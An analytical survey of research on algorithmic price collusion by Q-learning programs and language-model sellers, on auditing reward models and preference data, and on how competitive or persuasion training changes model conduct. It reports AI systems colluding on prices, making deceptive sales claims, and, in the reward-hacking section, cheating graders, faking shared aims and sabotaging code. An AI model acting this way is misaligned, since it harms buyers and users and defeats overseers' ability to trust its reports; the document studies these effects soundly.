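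Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers can buy either product or nothing, and a firm that cuts its price wins some, but never all, of its rival's customers. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

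The market's demand formula also gives the buyers' surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. For 100 potential customers, the results are:

| | Both charge 1.47 | One charges 1.47, the other 1.92 | Both charge 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.8, 11.8 | 33.8, 33.8 |
| Firms' total profit | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 59.0 | 32.7 |
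| Total for everyone | 116.1 | 107.6 | 100.2 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing between these two prices, and charging 1.92 counts as cooperating. Counting the buyers as well reverses the ranking of the three outcomes.

The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. Each firm could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each combination of the two previous prices and its own next price. An entry estimates the discounted future profit from choosing that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

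new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

If the old estimate and the best next estimate are both 5, and the firm earns 0.30, the new estimate is 5.0075. Learning is slow because each round changes only one entry, usually slightly. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle. They began by choosing prices at random, then experimented less and less. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them how demand worked or instructed them to collude.

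Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The first program's profit rose at once, but its total discounted profit fell by 3% to 4%. More than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable overall. Retaliation followed by forgiveness helped tit-for-tat sustain cooperation in Axelrod's tournament, and here it keeps prices high at the buyers' expense.

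### The profit-gain index

Calvano and colleagues measure how far firms have moved from competition towards monopoly with this index:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If a firm earns 18, and would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, the index is (18 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.8. An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits. Adding the same amount to all three profits doesn't change the result, so the index, unlike the price of anarchy, doesn't depend on where zero is set.

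The average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the average fell below 0.6 and many price cuts became profitable.

Because the index is calculated only from the firms' profits, it can miss harm to buyers. If both firms charged about 2.35, well above the monopoly price, they would lose so many customers that each would earn only the competitive profit of 22.3. The index would be 0, yet buyers would lose 61 points of surplus, compared with 39 under monopoly pricing. An auditor needs to report prices or buyers' surplus alongside the index.

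### Collusion or failure to learn?

High prices may also mean that the programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this possibility about a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs raised prices by restricting output. The effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and ignored the future. Such programs can't punish a rival for past behaviour, so punishment can't explain their high prices.

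Calvano and colleagues ran similar checks on their own programs. When the programs had no memory, their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone could explain. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 lowered the index from 0.85 to 0.16. In about half of the main runs, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path they followed, and on average the programs lost only about 0.2% of their potential profit through mistakes. Together with the response to forced price cuts, these results are good evidence of collusion in their simulation.

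Other work shows that whether pricing programs collude depends on how they explore. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms that experiment for a limited time can get stuck at high prices because they "never learn" the value of undercutting. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites simulations in which enough random exploration eliminated collusion, and notes little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) objects that judging programs only by their final behaviour treats exploration as a "costless pre-game". A firm learning in a real market would lose money on bad experiments.

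However, firms might not choose the amount of exploration that produces competition. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models two players who each choose how much their Q-learning program explores. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would in the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

High prices also don't require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses learning algorithms that reach them without storing enough information to make a threat. Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes some who argue that the high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning method produced them.

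The cause of high prices matters for predicting whether they will last. An auditor can freeze one pricing program and train a new one against it. If the new program earns more by undercutting, the old high price was partly a mistake, and a better competitor would probably bring it down. If the new program learns to keep its price high because cuts provoke retaliation, more training is unlikely to help buyers.

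The auditor should also give the programs enough time to adapt to new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with programs they had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A short test would have made the programs look much more competitive than they soon became.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes research on German petrol stations. In local markets with two firms, margins rose once both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that interaction between the programs matters, although we can't tell from margins alone whether the programs punished price cuts.

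### Language models as sellers

Language models can set sensible prices without first spending hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for their programs. Each model received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own past sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices, unlike the models that formed cartels by email in Vending-Bench Arena.

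Fish and colleagues told all the models to maximise long-run profit. In one prompt, they added that the models should not do anything to undermine profitability. In another, they told the models to consider risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They ran GPT-4 for 300 rounds, 21 times with each prompt. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and nearly monopoly profits. With the second, GPT-4 averaged a profit of 28.6, a profit gain of about 0.55.

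When Fish and colleagues asked models with each prompt whether lower prices sell more, the models answered yes in all 20 trials, so the second prompt didn't work by teaching them this. But in their plans, the models wrote more about maintaining prices with the first prompt and more about undercutting and exploring with the second.

To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by an average of 0.039, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes erased the model's other notes, which may explain part of the effect, but the opposite results suggest the content mattered. This test provides stronger evidence than a model's explanation alone, although the original plans rarely mentioned price wars explicitly.

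In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, against 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit gain was 4.90/11.46, or about 0.43. The average price was 1.79. If both sellers had charged that price in every round, the profit gain would have been about 0.89. Their prices must therefore have varied considerably, and a low profit gain does not mean buyers got a good deal.

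*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The original result therefore doesn't apply to every model and prompt.

Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but didn't eliminate the problem. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller had the largest effect. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and a budget of about $100. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also reports lower prices when the prompt told models to avoid collusion, and finds that collusion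 weakens when the sellers differ.

In the opening example, each seller gains 2 by fixing prices. If each must repay half of the buyers' loss when caught, the penalty is 3.5, so price-fixing is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 57%. Tripling the damages lowers that threshold to 19%.

### What an auditor has to specify

An auditor has to state whose gains and losses count before calling an outcome cooperative. For a price agreement, that means including at least the buyers, and perhaps suppliers and competitors outside the agreement.

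The next step is to check whether the simulation represents these people. In the pricing experiments, buyers are only a demand formula. No agent receives the buyers' surplus as a reward, but an auditor can calculate it. If outsiders are missing from the simulation, like the robbers' bank, the auditor has to estimate their losses separately. Whether outsiders can respond also matters, because a simulation that keeps new sellers out may make a price agreement look more stable than it would be in a real market.

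The auditor should separately record whether the coordination is lawful and whether outsiders can see it. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so programs that raise prices without communicating may escape it. Neither legality nor a model's own assurance is therefore a reliable test for harm. GPT-4 had reached high prices in experiments by Fish and colleagues, but when they asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

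Keeping records of the agents' messages, notes and prices makes coordination easier to detect, but price records alone may not be enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an audit that can miss high prices when the auditor doesn't know the sellers' costs, because the same prices would look competitive if the sellers had higher costs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain pricing programs and test them in simulations.

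Some coordination between rivals benefits outsiders, so penalising all of it would be a mistake. Suppose two car makers agree to carry out a safety test that costs each of them 1 and saves the public a total of 5 in accidents. Welfare falls by 2 if we count only the firms and rises by 3 if we count everyone. Without the agreement, each firm might skip the test for fear that its rival would skip it and charge less.

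A safety agreement can also hide a harmful one. Suppose the same firms used the standard to keep out a cheaper competitor, and buyers lost 4 as a result. The public would still be 1 better off, but the total for the firms and the public would fall by 1, even before counting the competitor's loss. The auditor should therefore assess the safety test and the exclusion separately, since the firms could keep the test without excluding the competitor.

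## Auditing reward models and preference data

A language model can learn to exploit people, or to deal with them fairly, without playing a game. In much of its training, it writes answers to prompts and a reward model scores them. Suppose a user asks how to sell a car with a faulty gearbox. If the reward model scores advice to hide the fault above advice to disclose it, training will make the language model more likely to recommend hiding it. Nobody has written this incentive down as a payoff, so an auditor has to look for it in the reward model's scores or in the human choices used to train the reward model.

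### Turning choices into rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started.

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

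P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If disclosing the fault scores 1.2 and hiding it scores 0.2, the formula predicts that raters will choose disclosure 73% of the time. The training loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater chose disclosure and 1.31 if the rater chose hiding, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The best-fitting gap between the scores would be 2.2 if 90% of raters chose disclosure and 0.41 if 60% did. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

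The buyer of the car is not one of the raters, so the buyer's loss affects the score only if the raters or their guidelines take it into account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, pooling their choices produces an implicit rule for combining preferences, and the result is not society's preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) audits whose opinions reward models favour.

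### How the scores change the model

In theory, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. Suppose the model originally recommends disclosing a fault with probability 0.2 and hiding it with probability 0.8, and disclosure scores 1 point more. With β at 1, the probability of disclosure rises to 0.40, so the model still usually recommends hiding the fault. With β at 3, it rises to 0.83.

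Two reward models that are equally accurate in tests can teach different habits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, using one reward model built on each. Two larger reward models stood in for human raters. Both small reward models picked the better answer in 79.8% of test pairs, and neither checked facts. But the one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, while the one built on Llama gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

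| | Before this training | After training with the Qwen reward model | After training with the Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model invents details about things that don't exist | 83% | 97% | 17% |
| Llama model does so | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen model leaves factual questions unanswered | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama model does so | 21% | 10% | 98% |

Neither reward model favoured agreeing with a user's mistake, and the trained models did this about as often as before training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training strengthens the habits a reward model favours, while habits it fails to detect persist. If the same holds for how models treat other people, training with a reward model that does not measure harm to third parties would leave a model's tendency to exploit them roughly unchanged.

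### Classifying values in preference data

An auditor can also start with the human choices. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, developed an early method for classifying the values in preference data:

1. They drew up seven classes of values from the literature on philosophy, ethics and technology.
2. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. On a trial set of 200, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
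3. They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to that whole dataset and two others.
4. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct.

Of the hand-labelled examples, 37% were about finding information for immediate use and 31% about gaining knowledge. Only 6% fell under empathy and helpfulness, and 3% under justice and rights. None of the seven classes covers competition or exploitation.

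These shares show which values appear in the data, but not which ones it rewards. In the full Anthropic dataset, the classifier assigned 33.84% of preferred answers and 33.71% of rejected ones to knowledge, and 1.76% of each to justice and rights. Since a reward model learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, a value that is equally common among preferred and rejected answers gives it little to learn from. A rare value can still have a strong effect if raters consistently prefer it. For example, only 30 of 1,000 pairs might contain one answer that is fair to a third party and one that isn't, but raters might choose the fair answer in 27 of those 30.

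An auditor should therefore count only the pairs in which the two answers differ in the feature being audited. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for style in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead derives written principles that explain which answers raters chose. A principle such as "prefer advice that gets the user the best deal" would give an auditor something specific to investigate.

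### Scoring matched answers

Two ordinary answers differ in many ways, so the fairer one may score higher for reasons unrelated to fairness. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore created pairs that differed mainly in one trait. A language model rewrote an answer to add the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that the effects of rewriting would mostly cancel out. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per trait.

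The same method could test for cooperation. Suppose a user who buys canned drinks asks how to reply to a supplier that wants $1.20 a can:

| Version | Advice |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Offer a larger order in return for a lower price |
| Competitive | Hold out for the lowest price the supplier will accept |
| Exploitative | Claim, falsely, that another supplier has offered $0.95 |

The auditor would write many such prompts, match the three answers to each for length and tone, and have people confirm that each answer fits its label. The labels should depend on what the answer recommends. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) includes a rating prompt with a useful rule for this: merely naming a value can never raise an answer's rating for it. The auditor would then compare the scores within each prompt.

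The exploitative version in this example also contains a lie, so a low score might reflect a preference for honesty rather than concern for the supplier. A second exploitative version without a lie would separate the two. For example, it could advise the user to wait until the supplier is desperate for cash and then offer less than the cans cost to make.

Surface features such as formatting, wordiness and tone can also produce a false result. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer changes when the preferred answer loses these features but keeps its content. If the cooperative answer scores 0.4 higher than the rejected one with bullet points and 0.1 lower without them, its lead came from the bullet points.

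Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures for each trait. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the trait. *Miscalibration* is the share in which it disagrees with most human judges. Both are needed because a reward model and a group of people could each prefer the cooperative answer in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree about 80 of them. The models they tested preferred list-like answers in 89.5% of pairs, but reward models disagreed with people in only about 15%, so people liked lists too. For vague answers and jargon, the disagreement was above 50%.

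A reward model can agree with its raters and still reward exploitation of someone other than the user. If raters judge the reply to the supplier only by how well it serves the user, they may prefer the false quote. A reward model that always agreed with them would then reward the false quote and have no miscalibration. The auditor should therefore also ask people, separately, how each answer treats the supplier.

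More recent audits have found further biases, again mostly in style and accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, along with biases towards particular models' styles and the order of answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons for a reward model's choices, tests them by editing the answers, and keeps those that pass. To find biases, it looks at cases where the reward model disagrees with people. No published audit appears to have scored matched cooperative, competitive and exploitative answers, so there is little direct evidence of how reward models treat the difference.

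### Ranking single words

The closest evidence comes from one-word answers, which are short enough to test exhaustively. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the same developer's reward model built on Llama ranked "freedom" first.

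Such rankings need careful reading. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common words, though word frequency shouldn't matter. The rankings for "worst thing" also weren't simply the reverse of those for "best thing". The ten models ranked several thousand people, things and concepts that internet users had also ranked. The models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the human ranking, compared with 0.55 with one another.

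In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between Gemma and Llama with a dictionary of words about agency and communion. In psychology, agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom". Communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love", "friends" and "support". They tested four reward models built on Gemma and six built on Llama, using 27 prompts about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

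For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43, which are moderate differences that leave a lot of overlap.

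The Llama group's preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma group. Its ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma group. A preference for agency can coexist with a preference for fairness. With the positive prompts, the Llama group ranked words about both authority and fairness higher than the Gemma group did, while the Gemma group ranked words about care and loyalty higher.

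Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Gemma and Llama in the underlying language models, even before instruction tuning. They then tested whether preference data could remove it by training new reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings.

| Preference data | Difference in agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|
| 77,000 pairs from one collection | Narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing |
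| 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to offset it |
| The same amounts, with a reward model built on Qwen | Qwen still differed from both Gemma and Llama at the largest amount |
| More than 630,000 pairs, in reward models by other developers | Still large |

More data reduces the difference, but no amount tested removed it in every case. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because those developers used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may also preserve its biases. The experiments in the first three rows used only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

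### From preferred answers to conduct

A reward model that gives "success" a high score might also score a fair contract above a false quote. Naming success as the greatest thing takes nothing from anyone, and even a preference for words about power would not mean that the model favors seizing it. Christian and colleagues expect the differences to carry over to language models trained with these reward models, but they didn't train any to check. Experiments by Wang and colleagues make this plausible, because the reward models' preferences changed what the trained models did. But those preferences were about invented details and unanswered questions, not how to treat another party.

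Scores for single answers can also miss harm that develops over a long interaction. For example, a reward model that scored only GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal to fix vending-machine prices would miss that Sol later broke the agreement.

Later training may preserve or change a model's habits. In three series of public models, Wang and colleagues found that heavy formatting increased during preference training and then stayed level through a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. How a model treats its partners might be less stable, especially if developers later train it to win.

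Evidence linking preference training to cooperation in games is still weak. *M-CARE* (2026) reports mutual cooperation in every round for two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, but in only 52.8% of rounds for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result can't be confidently linked to the preference for agency words, because each model played only ten matches and the models differ in much more than their values. *M-CARE* notes that isolating the effect would require comparing the same model before and after preference training. A more direct test would train two copies of one model, using reward models that score matched cooperative and exploitative answers differently, and then have both copies play the same social dilemmas.

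## What training to win does to language models

A researcher can test whether an objective changes a language model's behavior by training a model on it and comparing the result with a copy without that training. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* for three tasks that involve winning over an audience: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate, and posting about the news. After training, the models won more often and, in most cases, made more deceptive or inflammatory claims.

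### Training on an audience's choices

The training works like this:

1. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article and writes two messages based on it. Its instructions are to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages and choose one. Each has a short biography, often that of a film character such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
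3. The researchers train the model to produce the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. They discard the other message.

El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. Their second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. They used both methods to train two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 sources per task, and tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources.

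The audience then chose between messages from the trained and untrained versions of each model. To detect misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. For sales pitches, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch supported conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. Campaign messages and social media posts counted as disinformation if they contained a number that wasn't in the source. This test misses false claims that contain no numbers, and it counts true figures that the model added from elsewhere. GPT-4o also checked campaign messages for populist language and social media posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

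El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first number in each pair is the trained model's lead over an even split. Each simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons, not that people bought more. In the sales and election pairs, the gain and the misconduct also come from different trained models. The table gives both figures for the same model, trained with text feedback:

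| Model and task | Comparisons won | Misconduct measured | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
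| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

### How large the increases are

Most of these messages were acceptable both before and after training, so a large relative change can come from very few messages. Llama's 14.0% increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024. If training had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur more often than not, and one at least as large as the increase in Llama's election disinformation would occur about one time in five. Qwen's social media result is much stronger. The count rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance.

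The overall pattern is better evidence than most of the individual results. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five measures of misconduct. The exceptions were both for Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by 14.7% with rejection fine-tuning and 28.9% with text feedback. But the comparisons are not independent, because several share the same messages or the same untrained model.

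GPT-4o's labels could also be wrong. El and Zou checked 20 messages per measure by hand and found the labels mostly right, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that encouraged unsafe acts. When only 1% or 2% of messages are deceptive, even a low rate of false alarms can substantially inflate the count, and ten harmless examples per measure are too few to estimate that rate. However, false alarms should affect the trained and untrained models similarly unless training changes the style of the messages in a way that triggers them.

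Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57.1% after rejection fine-tuning, even though the training hardly helped the pitches win (they won only 50.1% of comparisons). So few pitches were flagged that the increase may be due to chance. It may also come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches are chosen. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase comes from the audience's choices.

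The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, and their advantage in elections was larger than before. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

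El and Zou then showed people pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, which covered 49 products, so the result is less certain than if 925 people had made one choice each. The result suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to real readers, but it doesn't show that they preferred the false claims.

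Neither audience experienced the consequences of its choices. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer might return the case, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the problem. A simulation in which each shopper chooses only once can't show whether a dishonest seller would still be ahead after a year.

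### Is competition the cause?

El and Zou attribute the misconduct to competitive pressure, but their training reward had another flaw. The audience chose between messages without seeing the sources, so it could not reliably tell which was accurate. The reward could therefore favor a false claim that made a message more appealing.

The competition during training was also mild. The same model wrote both messages, and neither could harm the other. The training would have been much the same if the audience had rated each message separately and El and Zou had kept the one with the higher rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of rewarding appeal without checking accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether having a rival makes a model behave worse.

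Competition has a clearer role once companies choose which models to use. If two sellers split the market equally and one switches to the trained Llama model, that seller's share rises to about 56%. The other then has a reason to switch too, which brings both back to 50%. Neither seller has gained anything, but buyers now read slightly more misleading pitches. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom. It happens only if the misleading model wins customers, so sellers would have no such reason to switch to the trained Qwen model, which gained hardly any.

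To separate the two causes, a researcher could train four copies of one model:

| | Audience sees only the messages | Audience can check them against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Each message rated alone | Appeal, no rival | Accuracy can count, no rival |
| Messages compete for one choice | Appeal, with a rival | Accuracy can count, with a rival |

If misconduct rose in both conditions in the left-hand column and in neither condition in the right-hand column, the unchecked claims would be the cause. If it rose more in the bottom row than in the top row, the rivalry would also be contributing. El and Zou did not train any model on a non-competitive reward, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

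### A change to Claude's training

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, with a focus on business skills and on robustness against agents that try to trick or exploit it. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending machine business, but Anthropic reports that it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals with other agents. Its final balance was 27% of its predecessor's when both models ran at "Max" reasoning effort and 73% when both ran at "High". It is therefore hard to tell how much removing the training reduced the final balance, especially because the new model also had unrelated problems, such as leaving its machine mostly empty.

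Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in the Arena, though less often than Opus 4.7, so the removed training did not cause all of the misconduct either.

This is valuable evidence because it comes from a developer that could inspect the training and gave up business performance to fix the problem. But Opus 4.8 also had other changes, and it was more honest in areas that have little to do with business, such as reporting flaws in code. Anthropic says it investigates how different training environments affect its models, but the system card does not compare two copies of one model that differ only in this training. The effect of this training could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

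The cause is also unclear from the description of the training. The business tasks might have rewarded profit without penalising false quotes, as Vending-Bench does. The adversarial agents might have taught the model to treat everyone as an opponent, or to answer tricks with tricks. The developer could find out by training separate copies of the model with only the business tasks, only the adversarial agents, both, and neither. If only the business tasks led to dishonesty, the developer could keep using the adversarial agents to protect the model against scams.

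### When reward hacking spreads

Training can make a model less honest even when no rival is involved. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on a narrow set of unsafe examples and found that the models also became harmful or deceptive in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers chose the bad examples in those experiments. A more realistic worry is that a model might discover bad behaviour on its own because a faulty reward reinforces it.

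MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because it was possible to cheat on them. One cheat is to make a program exit early with a signal that the grader counts as success, even though the program hasn't solved the problem.

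The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming agent. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

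When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misconduct. One explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to act as a rule-breaker generally, and a model with permission to cheat isn't breaking a rule. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked.

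The reward in these programming tasks came from a grader, and the model did not have to outperform anyone. A poorly specified reward can therefore cause broad misconduct without any competition. El and Zou's models might have changed as broadly, but the researchers tested them only on the kinds of task used in training. We don't know whether the model that made up the claim that a watch case was silicone would also be more likely to lie about its own work.

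The effect of framing also suggests a test for competitive training. A developer could train two copies of a model on a bargaining game, telling one in its prompt that bluffing is part of the game and the other that it must be honest. If both copies bluffed to win, but only the second became less honest with users, the problem would be the conflict between the instructions and the reward. El and Zou's models were like the second copy, because they were told to be faithful to the source but the reward didn't depend on whether they were.

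### Winning at games with fixed rules

Training to win can also have benefits. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on three games: noughts and crosses, a simplified poker with three cards, and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources. One model played both sides and received 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

After a small Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on games, its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games included none of the test questions. A larger Qwen model gained about as much, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that habits the models developed in the games, such as working through a problem case by case, also appeared in their solutions to math problems.

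The gain came partly from having an opponent that kept improving. When the small Qwen model instead trained on poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its average score on the reasoning tests fell slightly, to 33.4%. During training of this kind, its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, so it learned to beat that opponent without getting better at reasoning.

Self-play also needed a correction because a win is less impressive when the player had an advantage, such as moving first in noughts and crosses. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60% of games, with no draws. The first player's average reward is then 0.2, and the second player's is −0.2. Liu and colleagues subtract each side's average from its reward, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their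 reasoning, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

The improvement in reasoning did not require competition. The same Qwen model reached an average of 46.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Adding self-play after this training raised the average to 47.9%, so a developer who wants better reasoning might have a reason to include competitive games. That developer would need to know whether the games do any harm.

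Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and success at games, but not honesty, willingness to cooperate or treatment of weaker partners. The closest they came was a game called Truth and Deception, where the trained model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. This is weak evidence that the model had become more deceptive, because a copy trained only on noughts and crosses, which gives players nothing to lie about, won 79.9% of these games. The standard instruction-tuned version won 75.5% without any self-play. Most of the gain probably came from better general ability to play games.

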